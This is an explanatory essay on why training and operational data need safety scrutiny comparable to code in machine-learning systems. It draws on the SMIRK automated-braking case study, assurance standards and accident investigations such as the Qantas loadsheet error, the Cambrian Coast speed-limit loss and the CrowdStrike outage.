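# Data as a safety concern in machine-learning systems, and the difficulty of studying it without real-world data

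## Data, machine learning and safety assurance

A machine-learning component gets its behaviour from fitting a mathematical function to examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in conventional software. Engineers use machine learning when nobody knows how to write the rules, as with finding a person in a photograph. The examples then serve much of the purpose of a written design. If they are wrong or incomplete, the component can behave dangerously even though its code contains no mistakes. An outdated map or a mistyped setting can cause the same problem. Safety engineers have a well-established routine for checking code, and some argue that data needs an equally strict one.

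### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car when it is about to hit someone, because researchers had no open system of this kind to study together with its safety argument. With *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, they published the system's code, its images and the whole safety argument. SMIRK drives only in a simulator, and its makers warn against ever putting it into a real car.

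A radar detects objects ahead, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their present speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a pedestrian detector, which is a neural network (a large function, here with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers). When the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few hand-written rules catch impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The brakes come on only if the detection passes these checks, and always at full force.

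Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, use "hazard" to mean a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident in the wrong surroundings. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards: the system may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian does more serious harm, though an attentive driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Making the detector more sensitive reduces the first hazard but increases the second.

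Any claim that SMIRK is safe applies only inside its operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. The domain covers very easy driving conditions: a single-lane country road with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, clear daylight with the sun overhead, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

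Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence open to review, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case usually provides this confidence through a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, stress that this argument is valid only while its stated context and assumptions hold. They also set out AMLAS, the method SMIRK's makers followed, which produced 34 separate items of evidence even for one pedestrian in good weather.

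### From images to a braking decision

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the life of a machine-learning component into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. When a model fails a test, the developers go back to collect more data or train it again.

For a real car, data management would mean collecting real-world data by driving around with a camera, then having people draw a box around every pedestrian in every image. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong labels among the problems that can damage a detector's performance. SMIRK instead uses synthetic data from a simulator, which drew the images and supplied the outline of each figure. The team ran each of eight human figures from the simulator's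 catalogue through 616 scenarios with different walking speeds, directions and positions, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios contain spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which stand in for objects that should not trigger the brakes. The team also set requirements for the data. For example, a box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would.

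Next the developers divide the images into training data, to which they fit the component, and test data, which they keep apart and use to judge the result. Borg and colleagues kept two test sets, one for the developers' own checks and one for a final verification by engineers from a different company who had no part in building the detector. They divided the images by figure, so that no figure in the training data appears in a test set. The pedestrians in SMIRK's training data are three adults: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. The child and the construction worker appear only in the final verification set.

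Training itself is a piece of optimisation. Paterson and colleagues describe the training data as pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label, and assume that some unknown function $f$ links the two, so that $y = f(x)$. Training looks for a function $h$ that approximates $f$. In the common case it does so by adjusting the numbers inside $h$ to make the average error on the examples small:

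$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for each wrong answer. The expression doesn't define "pedestrian", so what counts as one depends on the pairs, the shape of the network and the fitting procedure. The network can use any regularity in the pairs that lowers the loss. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

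A trained detector gives each candidate a confidence score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a candidate counts as a pedestrian. SMIRK's developers had held back about a fifth of the development images for this kind of tuning. (Machine-learning engineers call this validation, which in software engineering means an independent check that a system meets its users' needs.) They used those 27,843 images to look for a threshold that would give about one false positive per thousand images, and arrived at 0.448. The finished system uses this threshold. A different set of images would probably have led to a different threshold, and the car would then brake on different occasions.

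One requirement tested is that the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. To score an image, the testers divide the area shared by the detector's box $A$ and the true box $B$ by the area that the two cover together, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, and count a score of 0.5 or more as a hit. This measure is crude, and Borg and colleagues show an image that scores 0.3, formally a false positive, even though the box lies on the pedestrian and braking would have been correct. So they also tested the complete system, with the brakes connected, in 38 simulated scenarios. They picked these from 2,754 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions occurs at least once.

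### Out of the simulator

The work on SMIRK ends at this point, but a version deployed on real roads would also depend on operational data, meaning the inputs, settings and reference data that a system uses while in service. The inputs are the camera images and radar signals. The settings include the four-second limit, the 0.448 cut-off and the threshold at which the second network rejects an image as unfamiliar. The reference data would probably include a map. The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system that works only on motorways and uses satellite positioning to tell whether it is on one. Satellite positioning gives only coordinates, so the car needs a map to identify its location as, for example, a single-lane country road. If the map is ten years old, the system may switch itself on in what is now a suburb.

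Even if the map is right and the car stays inside its operating domain, the car can meet data unlike the data its makers trained and tested it on. This difference is called distribution shift. The National Academies give three causes. The training data may cover part of the operating domain poorly, as in SMIRK's catalogue, where every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. Simulated images may differ from real ones. The mix of cases may also change, so that rare cases become common.

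The last cause is the least obvious, and a little arithmetic helps. Let $m_k$ be the share of pedestrians that the detector misses in condition $k$, and $w_k$ the share of encounters that fall under that condition. The overall miss rate is

$$M = \sum_k w_k\, m_k$$

The weights $w_k$ make up the operational profile, which records how often each condition in the operating domain occurs in actual use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 2% of adults and 20% of children. If 5% of the people in the test data are children, the overall miss rate is 2.9%, well under SMIRK's limit of 7%. On a country road beside a school, where half the pedestrians are children, the miss rate is 11%, even though the code and the network are unchanged and the original result still accurately describes the test data.

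### How engineers assure conventional software

Industries have their own standards for safety-related software, such as DO-178C for aircraft, EN 50128 for railways and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Hawkins and colleagues argue that these standards share a few basic principles. Engineers start from the hazards and write down what the software must do about each. They break those requirements into more detailed ones without losing the original intent, and show through review, testing and sometimes mathematical proof that the finished program satisfies them. They also look for dangerous behaviour that the design itself has introduced. The more the software contributes to the risk, the more evidence they need.

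Requirements are usually broken down in two steps. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) describes high-level requirements as stating what the software must do and low-level requirements as stating how, often with formulae or outline code, in enough detail that a programmer can write the program without guessing. Traceability is the record of the links from hazard to requirement to code to test.

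SMIRK's radar logic is a good example of conventional software. It calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed, $t = d/v$, and does nothing further until $t$ falls below four seconds. A car travelling at 70 km/h reaches that threshold about 78 metres from a pedestrian standing in the road. A reviewer can read the rule and check whether four seconds is enough time to stop, as SMIRK's developers did using braking distances. A tester can try values of 3.9 and 4.1 seconds and see whether the program responds correctly to each.

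Written requirements can be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues recount the landing of Lufthansa Flight 2904 at Warsaw in 1993. The high-level requirement that the aircraft must not deploy its spoilers and thrust reversers in the air was sound. In simplified form, the detailed version let the spoilers deploy only with more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or with the wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and the thrust reversers only on the first condition. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway, so one gear carried no weight and the wheel on the ground slid without spinning fast enough. The software did what its specification required, the aircraft ran off the runway, and two people died. But anyone who reads the specification afterwards can identify the two conditions that failed.

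### What has no counterpart

Banks and Ashmore use nearly the same task as their illustration. A hypothetical unmanned aircraft has to work out whether it has landed on a rough strip. A neural network trained on recorded landings does this from accelerometer, height and airspeed readings. The network contains an equivalent of the 12-ton and 72-knot thresholds, but nobody wrote it down or can look it up.

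This step is missing when behaviour is learned. Engineers can still identify hazards, set requirements for the whole system, demand more evidence where the risk is greater, and review the code that surrounds and runs the network. However, they have no low-level requirements for the learned behaviour, so they cannot trace it from requirement to code or review it line by line. SMIRK's detector, for example, contains 7.5 million numbers, none of which can be traced to a particular requirement. Banks and Ashmore conclude that, for learned behaviour, practice at the time could adequately meet only the first and last of the principles drawn up by Hawkins and colleagues, the ones about hazards and proportionate confidence. They add that if engineers could specify the exact behaviour they wanted, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety-related job.

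Testing is still possible, but it proves less. A tester of the radar logic knows that its behaviour changes at four seconds and can test both sides of that threshold, but no one knows where in the space of possible images the detector's answer changes. The National Academies point out that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input "between" training examples will get an answer between theirs. They add that some machine-learning methods have difficulty providing this.

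Training data is the candidate to replace low-level requirements in a learned component. According to the National Academies, the component's specification is its set of training examples, and this specification is always incomplete. Banks and Ashmore call the training data an abstract form of the low-level requirements. The comparison is useful but slightly overstates what the data covers. A requirement such as "under four seconds" applies to every object that will ever come down the road, while a training image covers only itself and, in some cases, images similar to it.

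Part of the old routine carries over if engineers apply it to the data. Borg and colleagues drew up a table that links each safety requirement to the data requirements that support it. For example, the detector must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, so the data must include images of every type of pedestrian in the operating domain. Engineers can therefore trace a hazard to a requirement and then to images, but no further. Borg and colleagues also formally inspected their requirements and their data plan, and the first inspection found that two requirements were missing, on the size and the appearance of pedestrians.

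Aviation regulators make a similar division. Under the "learning assurance" scheme of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, traditional development assurance covers the system as a whole, and an adapted process covers its learned part. How to join the two is still an open problem. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a key remaining challenge is to define the operating domain at each level, from the whole system down to the neural network, and keep those definitions traceable to one another.

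### The data viewpoint

Engineers often describe one system from several viewpoints. When they take the data viewpoint, they examine a system's safety by following its data rather than its software, hardware or people. In software terms, SMIRK consists of five Python modules and two trained networks. An engineer following the data asks which figures are in the catalogue, how tightly the boxes fit, which figures ended up in which set, and which images determined the value 0.448.

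Data can also be a safety concern in systems that don't use machine learning. The Data Safety Guidance of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) includes examples such as data on the layout of Britain's railway signals, the position of underwater obstructions in shipping channels and a patient's treatment. Its central concept is the data property, a characteristic such as accuracy, completeness or timeliness whose loss can create a hazard. A loosely drawn box lacks accuracy, a catalogue without girls lacks completeness, and a ten-year-old map lacks timeliness. Each is a data fault, meaning an error, gap, bias or unwanted change in data that can lead to unsafe behaviour.

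The breakdown of traceability makes it plausible that data deserves the scrutiny engineers give to code, but it does not show how often data faults hurt anyone or whether closer scrutiny would catch them. Both questions are hard to study without real-world data, as SMIRK illustrates. Borg and colleagues decided who walks along its country roads by using the simulator's catalogue rather than traffic observations or accident statistics. They say so openly, and the choice is reasonable for a system that operates only in the simulator. The resulting 185 gigabytes of images show no real person, and the team could share them with everyone. A manufacturer's recordings of real streets would be far better evidence about real pedestrians, but they contain people's faces, may be very valuable to competitors, and rarely include the near-collisions that matter most.

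## The argument that data needs as much scrutiny as code

The claim that data deserves the same scrutiny as code is no longer unusual. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe a recent shift towards treating the quality and representativeness of driving data as equivalent to code for safety purposes. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. With the code fixed, a change in the training data can change the function that the component computes.
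2. The examples stand in for the detailed specification, so a gap in the data is a gap in the requirements.
3. Operational data can change a system's behaviour after release without passing through the controls on code.
4. Code has established assurance levels and coverage measures, and data mostly has not.

The conclusion also depends on the principle that more risk calls for more evidence. This principle is familiar from software, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) extends it to data.

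### Premise 1: the same code can compute a different function

Suppose a program has to tell pedestrians from roadside objects by height alone. Its training data, invented for this example, consists of three objects with heights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 metres, a child of 1.2 metres, and two adults of 1.7 and 1.9 metres. The training code averages the heights in each group and puts the boundary $b$ halfway between the two averages:

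$$b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.5+0.7+0.9}{3} + \frac{1.2+1.7+1.9}{3}\right) = \frac{0.7+1.6}{2} = 1.15$$

The program counts anything taller than 1.15 metres as a pedestrian, so it recognises the child, who is 1.2 metres tall. If the child is missing from the training data, the pedestrians' average height rises to 1.8 metres and the boundary to 1.25, and the program will miss a child of 1.2 metres. If the child is in the data but somebody has labelled the child as an object, the objects' average height rises as well and the boundary moves to 1.31. The code is the same in all three cases, so a reviewer who compares the versions line by line will find no difference.

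Checking the program against its own training data doesn't reveal the fault, because each version classifies all its training examples as labelled. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe a trained model as "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. They conclude that training can't also serve as verification. Separate test data would reveal the fault only if it included correctly labelled examples of children.

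A different training rule gives different results. The last column below puts the boundary halfway between the tallest object and the shortest pedestrian.

| Training data | Halfway between the averages | Halfway between the closest pair |
|---|---|---|
| All six examples | 1.15 m | 1.05 m |
| Child missing | 1.25 m | 1.30 m |
| Child labelled as an object | 1.31 m | 1.45 m |
| Tallest adult missing | 1.08 m | 1.05 m |

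Under the closest-pair rule, removing the tallest adult does not change the function, so the premise says only that a change in the data "can" change it. The two columns also differ when the data is the same, because the function depends on both the data and the learning procedure. With a neural network, it also depends on chance. Salay and colleagues note that training on the same data may produce a different network, because the optimisation can settle on any of several solutions. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, therefore want developers to record the training data, the model structure and every training setting, including the random number seeds, so that somebody can repeat the training.

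### Premise 2: a gap in the data is a gap in the requirements

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and others, concludes that the dataset must count as part of the specification and meet the same demands, such as correctness, completeness and consistency. It illustrates why with the difficulty of defining a pedestrian in words instead of relying on examples. The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which is no easier to find in an image.

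Banks and Ashmore started from the seven properties that DO-178C requires of low-level requirements and derived nine areas in which engineers need confidence in training data.

| Low-level requirements must be | So training data must |
|---|---|
| Compliant with the high-level requirements | Be sufficient, and cover both normal and abnormal conditions |
| Accurate and consistent | Have the correct form and meaning, and not contradict itself |
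| Traceable | Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| Algorithmically correct | Relate to that intent, be free of bias, and have the correct form and meaning |
| Verifiable, compatible with the target computer, and in line with standards | Meet the same three conditions |

Their landing detector shows why some of these are hard to achieve. On wet ground, stray reflections can make the laser altimeter read too high, and in a very smooth landing the accelerometers register almost nothing. The recording then looks like flight but is labelled "landing", and the designers may have to add another sensor to separate the two. An altimeter can also fail and report 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. If the training data contains no such case, nobody has decided what the detector should do. If the team could record landings only in certain weather, the operator may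 have to restrict flights until more data is available. Banks and Ashmore suggest that all nine areas are necessary but don't claim the list is complete.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, object that a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification", because it is incomplete and may not represent the inputs that the system will meet. These are good reasons to distrust the substitution, but developers make it anyway, so they are also reasons to check the data closely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) still calls for training and validation datasets that are "sufficient to encode the requirements".

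The premise is overstated in one respect. The height classifier's training data has no examples between 1.2 and 1.7 metres, yet it correctly classifies a teenager of 1.5 metres. A programmer may notice a gap in a written specification and ask about it, but the fitting procedure fills a gap in the data without anyone making a decision, sometimes well and sometimes badly.

Engineers can also write part of the specification themselves, so data replaces only the part that nobody knows how to write. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adds the distance and degree of concealment at which the system must still detect a pedestrian, and the number of consecutive misses it can tolerate.

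Kuwajima and colleagues instead treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design. They would have the customer and developer agree at the start on the mix of conditions in the test data, for example 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and on the performance required in each. On this view, a gap in the training data is a design fault that testing can catch, but a gap in the test data is a missing requirement that may go unnoticed until the system is in service.

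### Premise 3: behaviour can change after release

Suppose the height classifier keeps its boundary in a settings file, and a technician mistypes 1.15 as 1.51. The program now misses every child under a metre and a half. The code has not changed since it passed review, so unless the company also reviews its settings files, nobody checks the change before it takes effect.

A system can also get worse without anyone changing it, because distribution shift can grow after release. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend that developers either keep updating the model or at least check operational data against the test data. This check is difficult if nobody recorded which conditions the test data represents.

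Many developers of automated vehicles also retrain their models on purpose. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which developers collect wrong predictions and labelling errors from vehicles in service, correct the labels, retrain the model and deploy it again. They report that Tesla's version has taken in more than nine billion miles of driving. Salay and colleagues warn that changing the training set may produce a network with a very different internal structure, even if it behaves similarly, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Each round of retraining therefore creates new assessment work.

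A company can control all of these changes by reviewing settings as it reviews code and treating each retrained model as a new release. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance similarly requires data safety principles to hold through all changes, reuse and redeployment. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on the company. It holds wherever only code edits trigger a review.

### Premise 4: code has levels and measures that data lacks

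ISO 26262 gives safety requirements an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level determines how strongly the standard recommends each method. For handling errors in the software architecture, the standard strongly recommends only graceful degradation at level C, meaning a fallback to reduced service. At level D, it also strongly recommends independent parallel redundancy, so that a second component can take over. Engineers use coverage measures to see how much of the program their tests have exercised.

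Salay and colleagues examined the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units and found that about 40% don't apply to machine-learning components at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes can't be applied to a neural network. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which people go through the implementation step by step.

Salay and Czarnecki later estimated how much of this loss comes from having no specification and how much from being unable to interpret the implementation. For each method $m$ and integrity level $a$, they set the weight $R(m,a)$ to 1 if the standard recommends the method and 2 if it highly recommends it. They set $C(m)$ to 1 if the method still works under the condition in question and to 0 if it doesn't. The score is the weighted share of methods that survive:

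$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

Averaged over the four levels, the scores are:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector built on a neural network usually has both problems. But the scores count methods without measuring how many faults each one would have caught. They also describe what engineers lose when they apply a code standard to a learned component, and leave open whether data has suitable measures of its own.

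The word "mostly" in the premise is accurate, because some such measures exist but they are incomplete. Kuwajima and colleagues mention CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 risks for computer vision, and suggest that test data could count as covering the problem if it included all of them. This is difficult because the number of combinations of conditions grows very quickly. The Safety-Critical Systems Club has proposed assurance levels for data, and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, lists properties that datasets should have. Abbaspour and colleagues find that the literature has done little to turn such properties into measurable limits and verifiable evidence. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, notes that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't define how AI systems should comply with the integrity levels.

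### Can data cause harm at all?

The Safety-Critical Systems Club says that mistakes in data, or inappropriate uses of it, have been factors in documented accidents. It concedes that, strictly speaking, "data can neither cause nor prevent harm". A wrong label on a disk injures nobody until a system uses it. But code is also harmless until a processor runs it and a machine acts on the result, so this is no more a reason to ignore data than to ignore code.

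Burton describes the steps that lead from a fault to an unsafe action. Applied to the height classifier, they are:

1. **Cause.** The training data or the design of the model has a limitation. Here, the training data contains no children.
2. **Insufficiency.** The trained model has a weakness as a result. The boundary is at 1.25 metres.
3. **Triggering condition.** An input arrives that exposes the weakness. A child of 1.2 metres steps into the road.
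4. **Error.** The model gives a wrong output, "object".
5. **Failure.** Later checks don't compensate for the error, and the car doesn't brake.

The sequence explains how a data fault can remain harmless for years, perhaps because no small child crosses the road or because a second sensor always corrects the error. Engineers can intervene at several points in the sequence by adding children to the training data, testing with short pedestrians, or having the car slow down near schools.

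### Good data does not guarantee a safe model

Suppose the objects the height classifier has to recognise include five-metre lamp posts. A single height boundary can't separate people from both bollards and lamp posts, however many correctly labelled examples the classifier is trained on.

Delseny and colleagues call this kind of problem approximation error, the distance between the function the developers want and the closest one their type of model can represent. They distinguish it from estimation error, which arises because the training data is only a sample, and from optimisation error, which arises when training stops at a solution that isn't the best available. Of the three, only estimation error depends on the choice of training data.

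Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector also includes causes that have little to do with data faults. The network may react strongly to tiny changes in an image, or its confidence scores may not match its real chance of being right. For false detections caused by distribution shift, he lists only a check during operation for inputs unlike the training data, and no remedy at the design stage.

For this reason, the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls for one argument about the data and how developers managed it, and another about the model and how it learned. The objection is correct, but the four premises don't include the claim that good data is sufficient. Correct code isn't sufficient either, as the landing of Flight 2904 showed.

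### Can checks on the system replace good data?

A stronger objection is that good data may not be necessary. Delseny and colleagues ask whether data quality and representativeness are both essential for a machine-learning model in a critical system. They ask because nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown, and they think representativeness may be impossible to achieve for images from an open environment. They suggest limiting the consequences instead, through monitoring, redundancy, and mechanisms that mask errors or recover from them.

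Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians and a second sensor catches 90% of those misses. (Burton calls this share the diagnostic coverage.) The combined system misses

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.90) = 0.002,$$

or 0.2%, a tenfold improvement with no change to the training data. But if both sensors have trouble with small children, the second may catch only half of the misses, and the combined figure is then 1%.

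Delseny and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Redundancy works best when the components are dissimilar, so that they don't fail together, but engineers generally use machine learning where no other technique performs as well. They also say that monitors for unfamiliar inputs are still a research topic and their reliability "is not guaranteed". Sometimes a simple conventional program can monitor the learned component and take control when necessary, but Banks and Ashmore warn that this could cancel the benefit of using machine learning. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) similarly argues that system design can make a data-driven component less critical, but can rarely remove it completely from the safety-critical path.

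Such checks also need data. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs has to learn from examples what is familiar, and the 90% in the calculation is only as reliable as the tests that produced it. Burton adds that for some errors, such as missed pedestrians, there may be no effective check during operation, which makes the design, and therefore the training data, more important. System checks can lower the data quality required, but engineers still need to know how the data falls short to choose the right checks.

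Delseny and colleagues also discuss requiring only the test data to be representative, an idea they call "still very controversial" within their working group. A developer could then use any training data, as long as the model passed a representative test. They worry that weak training data would be discovered late, when it is expensive to fix, and that the process would lose one level of verification. The process would also rely on the test data alone for representativeness, so that data would need more scrutiny.

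### What "comparable to code" means

"Data is comparable to code" can mean that data faults are the same kind of problem as code faults. It can also mean that data faults are as frequent or as severe as code faults.

The argument supports giving data the same kind of scrutiny as code. Data helps determine what the system does and replaces part of the specification, and a fault in it can lead to an unsafe action just as a programming error can. Salay and colleagues find that although learned components have distinctive faults, they fail in the same way as a faulty program, by giving an incorrect output for some input. A car that doesn't brake for a child does the same harm whether the cause is a missing training example or a sign error in the code. This is enough to justify including data in a hazard analysis and asking for evidence about it.

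Showing that the two are equally frequent or severe isn't enough. The height classifier looks alarming partly because it has only six examples. Suppose each example appears a thousand times. If one of the thousand children is missing, the averaging rule moves the boundary by less than a tenth of a millimetre. If all the children are missing, the boundary moves to 1.25 metres, as before. A large dataset can limit the effect of a stray error, but not the effect of leaving out a whole group. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of risk unless one also knows how they are distributed.

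Comparing data and code faults by frequency would require figures for each step in Burton's sequence: how often data has a given fault, how often the fault weakens the model, how often a triggering input arrives, and how often the later checks fail. The comparison would also need corresponding figures for code. Reasoning from the four premises can't supply these figures, but accident investigations and controlled experiments can supply some of them. Burton also says that engineering judgement has to be combined with measured correlations between the properties of inputs, models and safety evidence.

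## Accident investigations in which data was a cause

Investigators trace an event back to its necessary causes, so their reports are good evidence of whether and how data faults have led to danger. In the cases below from an airline, a railway and a security company, nothing that failed had learned its behaviour from examples, so people could read or reconstruct most of the steps from fault to danger. The causes are much harder to establish in the cases involving Waymo's driverless taxis, which do contain learned components.

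### A passenger list with 51 people missing

On 1 December 2024, bad weather forced a Qantas Boeing 737 flying from Perth to Sydney to land in Canberra. Of its 172 passengers, 17 got off and 155 stayed on for the flight to Sydney. To plan that flight, a member of staff created a new entry in the airline's departure control system and typed the code for a Boeing 717 by mistake. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, the 717 had 125 seats and the 737 had 176. The system automatically removed all 11 business-class passengers from the flight and put at least 40 others on standby.

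The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loadsheet error not communicated prior to 737 take-off* (2025) describes a flight whose loadsheet left out passengers because of a wrong code. A staff member noticed and corrected the code, but this did not restore the missing passengers. The loadsheet, which gives the pilots the aircraft's weight, therefore understated it by 4,291 kg, or about 84 kg for each missing passenger. As a result, the pilots calculated take-off speeds that were 3 to 4 knots too low. They had chosen to use the full runway and to leave the headwind out of the calculation, which gave them some extra margin, and the aircraft took off safely. The captain recalled that it was "slightly slow" to accelerate.

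The data was no longer complete, because 51 of the 155 passengers were missing from the list. The shortened list still gave a believable number of passengers for a 737, but several people noticed something odd. A customer service agent asked about the 51 passengers. The duty manager tried to restore them, failed, and assumed that load control already knew. The load controller saw a large discrepancy with the inbound flight, but was advised to use the figure in the system because airport staff had confirmed it. The captain thought the figure was lower because passengers had got off. That would have meant that 68 passengers had got off instead of 17, but no procedure required anyone to tell the crew the real number.

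The load control manager found the error before the aircraft left. A call to the captain's phone went unanswered, and the crew had switched off the company radio channel so that they could enter the loadsheet data undisturbed. A gate agent received the message by radio and believed that the cabin manager had overheard it and would tell the pilots, who learned of the error only once they were in the air.

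Qantas now requires a headcount when passenger numbers disagree, and the ATSB reports that load controllers will be able to message the cockpit directly. Neither measure stops the system from dropping passengers when somebody enters a smaller aircraft. The airline had a similar problem earlier, in May 2014, when another of its 737s felt nose-heavy on take-off from Perth and exceeded its calculated take-off safety speed by about 25 knots. The Safety-Critical Systems Club attributes this mainly to incorrect passenger data.

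### Speed limits that never reached the trains

The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has no signals beside the track. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which the driver sees on a screen. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed limits, all on the approach to level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. Restarting the radio block centre erased the temporary limits from its memory but not the permanent ones, so a second system, GEST, had to send it the temporary limits again after every restart.

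The radio block centre restarted itself late on 19 October, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. This time GEST sent no temporary speed limits, and four trains ran without them the next morning. The fourth went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, and its driver was the first to report a fault with his screen. Nobody was on the crossing, and there was no accident.

According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the part of GEST's program that sends the limits had stopped working, probably because it tried to read a corrupted database. RAIB uses "probable" for something highly likely but not quite certain. Investigators could show that a corrupted database would have produced this failure, but they could not exclude a power problem, electromagnetic interference or some other software fault. They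 could not be certain because staff restoring the service had deleted the database on the supplier's advice and had not saved the logs, which the system then overwrote. To reconstruct the failure, the supplier had to reverse-engineer its own software and test a replica of the system in France, because little of the original design documentation could be found.

Before releasing the trains after a restart, signallers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list. They could not see the problem because the part of GEST that had failed also supplied their screen. The screen still showed the limits from before the restart, marked with green flags, and these matched the list. The data had probably lost its integrity in the database, its completeness on the trains, and its timeliness on the signallers' display.

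The safety argument depended on this check. The signalling had to meet the highest of four safety integrity levels, which allows about one dangerous random failure in a billion hours. GEST met only the second-lowest level, and the supplier relied on the signallers to make up the difference. Their check could work only if the limits reached their screen by a separate route from the one GEST used to send them to the radio block centre. Nobody had written this down as a requirement, and the engineers in Spain who developed the software probably did not know about it. The relevant test would not have revealed the problem.

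Some of the safety evidence was also out of date. It came largely from a French high-speed line that was still under development. The French project later moved its temporary limits into permanent memory, mainly so that track maintenance staff would not have to check them after a restart, and this unintentionally removed the weakness. The Welsh line kept the older design. Its independent assessor had asked for proof that the French version had been fully assessed, but accepted a review by the French railway that predated the change.

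Only one of the six causal factors RAIB lists is the missing upload and the probably corrupted database behind it. The others concern the software, the memory, the display and how people designed and approved the system. For example, GEST could have checked the database for corruption before using it, and warned the signallers. RAIB made five recommendations, including better safety assurance by Network Rail, a process for saving the data that investigators need, and a technical solution that no longer relies on signallers to verify the limits. Letters from the rail regulator, Stewart (2023) and Stewart (2024), mark three of the five as closed, meaning the regulator plans no further action on them.

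### A content update that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. It updates the software with new releases and, more often, with small files describing the latest patterns of attack. On 19 July 2024 one of these files made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes such files as "configuration data" and distinguishes them from both code and the machine-learning models in the same product.

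The program compares each pattern in a file with a list of values that describe what is happening on the computer. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a kind of pattern with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never read the missing value. One pattern in the July file had a specific value in field 21 instead. To check it, the program read past the end of the list into memory it could not use, which crashed Windows.

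Several checks missed the mismatch:

- The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in field 21.
- A validation program compared the July file with a written definition that promised 21 values, and passed it.
- The company ran its stress test on each new kind of pattern, with a specially made example, and did not repeat it for every new file.
- It did not release the file in stages, which would have exposed the fault on a small group of machines first.

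The file matched its own definition, so it is difficult to say what was wrong with it. The property lost was consistency between the data and the code that read it. In Burton's sequence, the code contained the weakness and the file was the triggering condition. CrowdStrike attributes the failure to a "confluence" of the mismatch, a missing safeguard in the code and a missing test. There is a good case for calling this a software fault.

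The outage is better evidence that data can change a system's behaviour without passing through the controls on code. New releases of the program went through functional tests, stress tests and Microsoft's certification, but the July file reached the same computers through a quicker process. CrowdStrike has since corrected the code and added the missing safeguard. It now also tests every new set of patterns and releases it in stages, much as a careful company would do with code. This is CrowdStrike's account of its own failure, although it hired two outside firms to review the code and the process.

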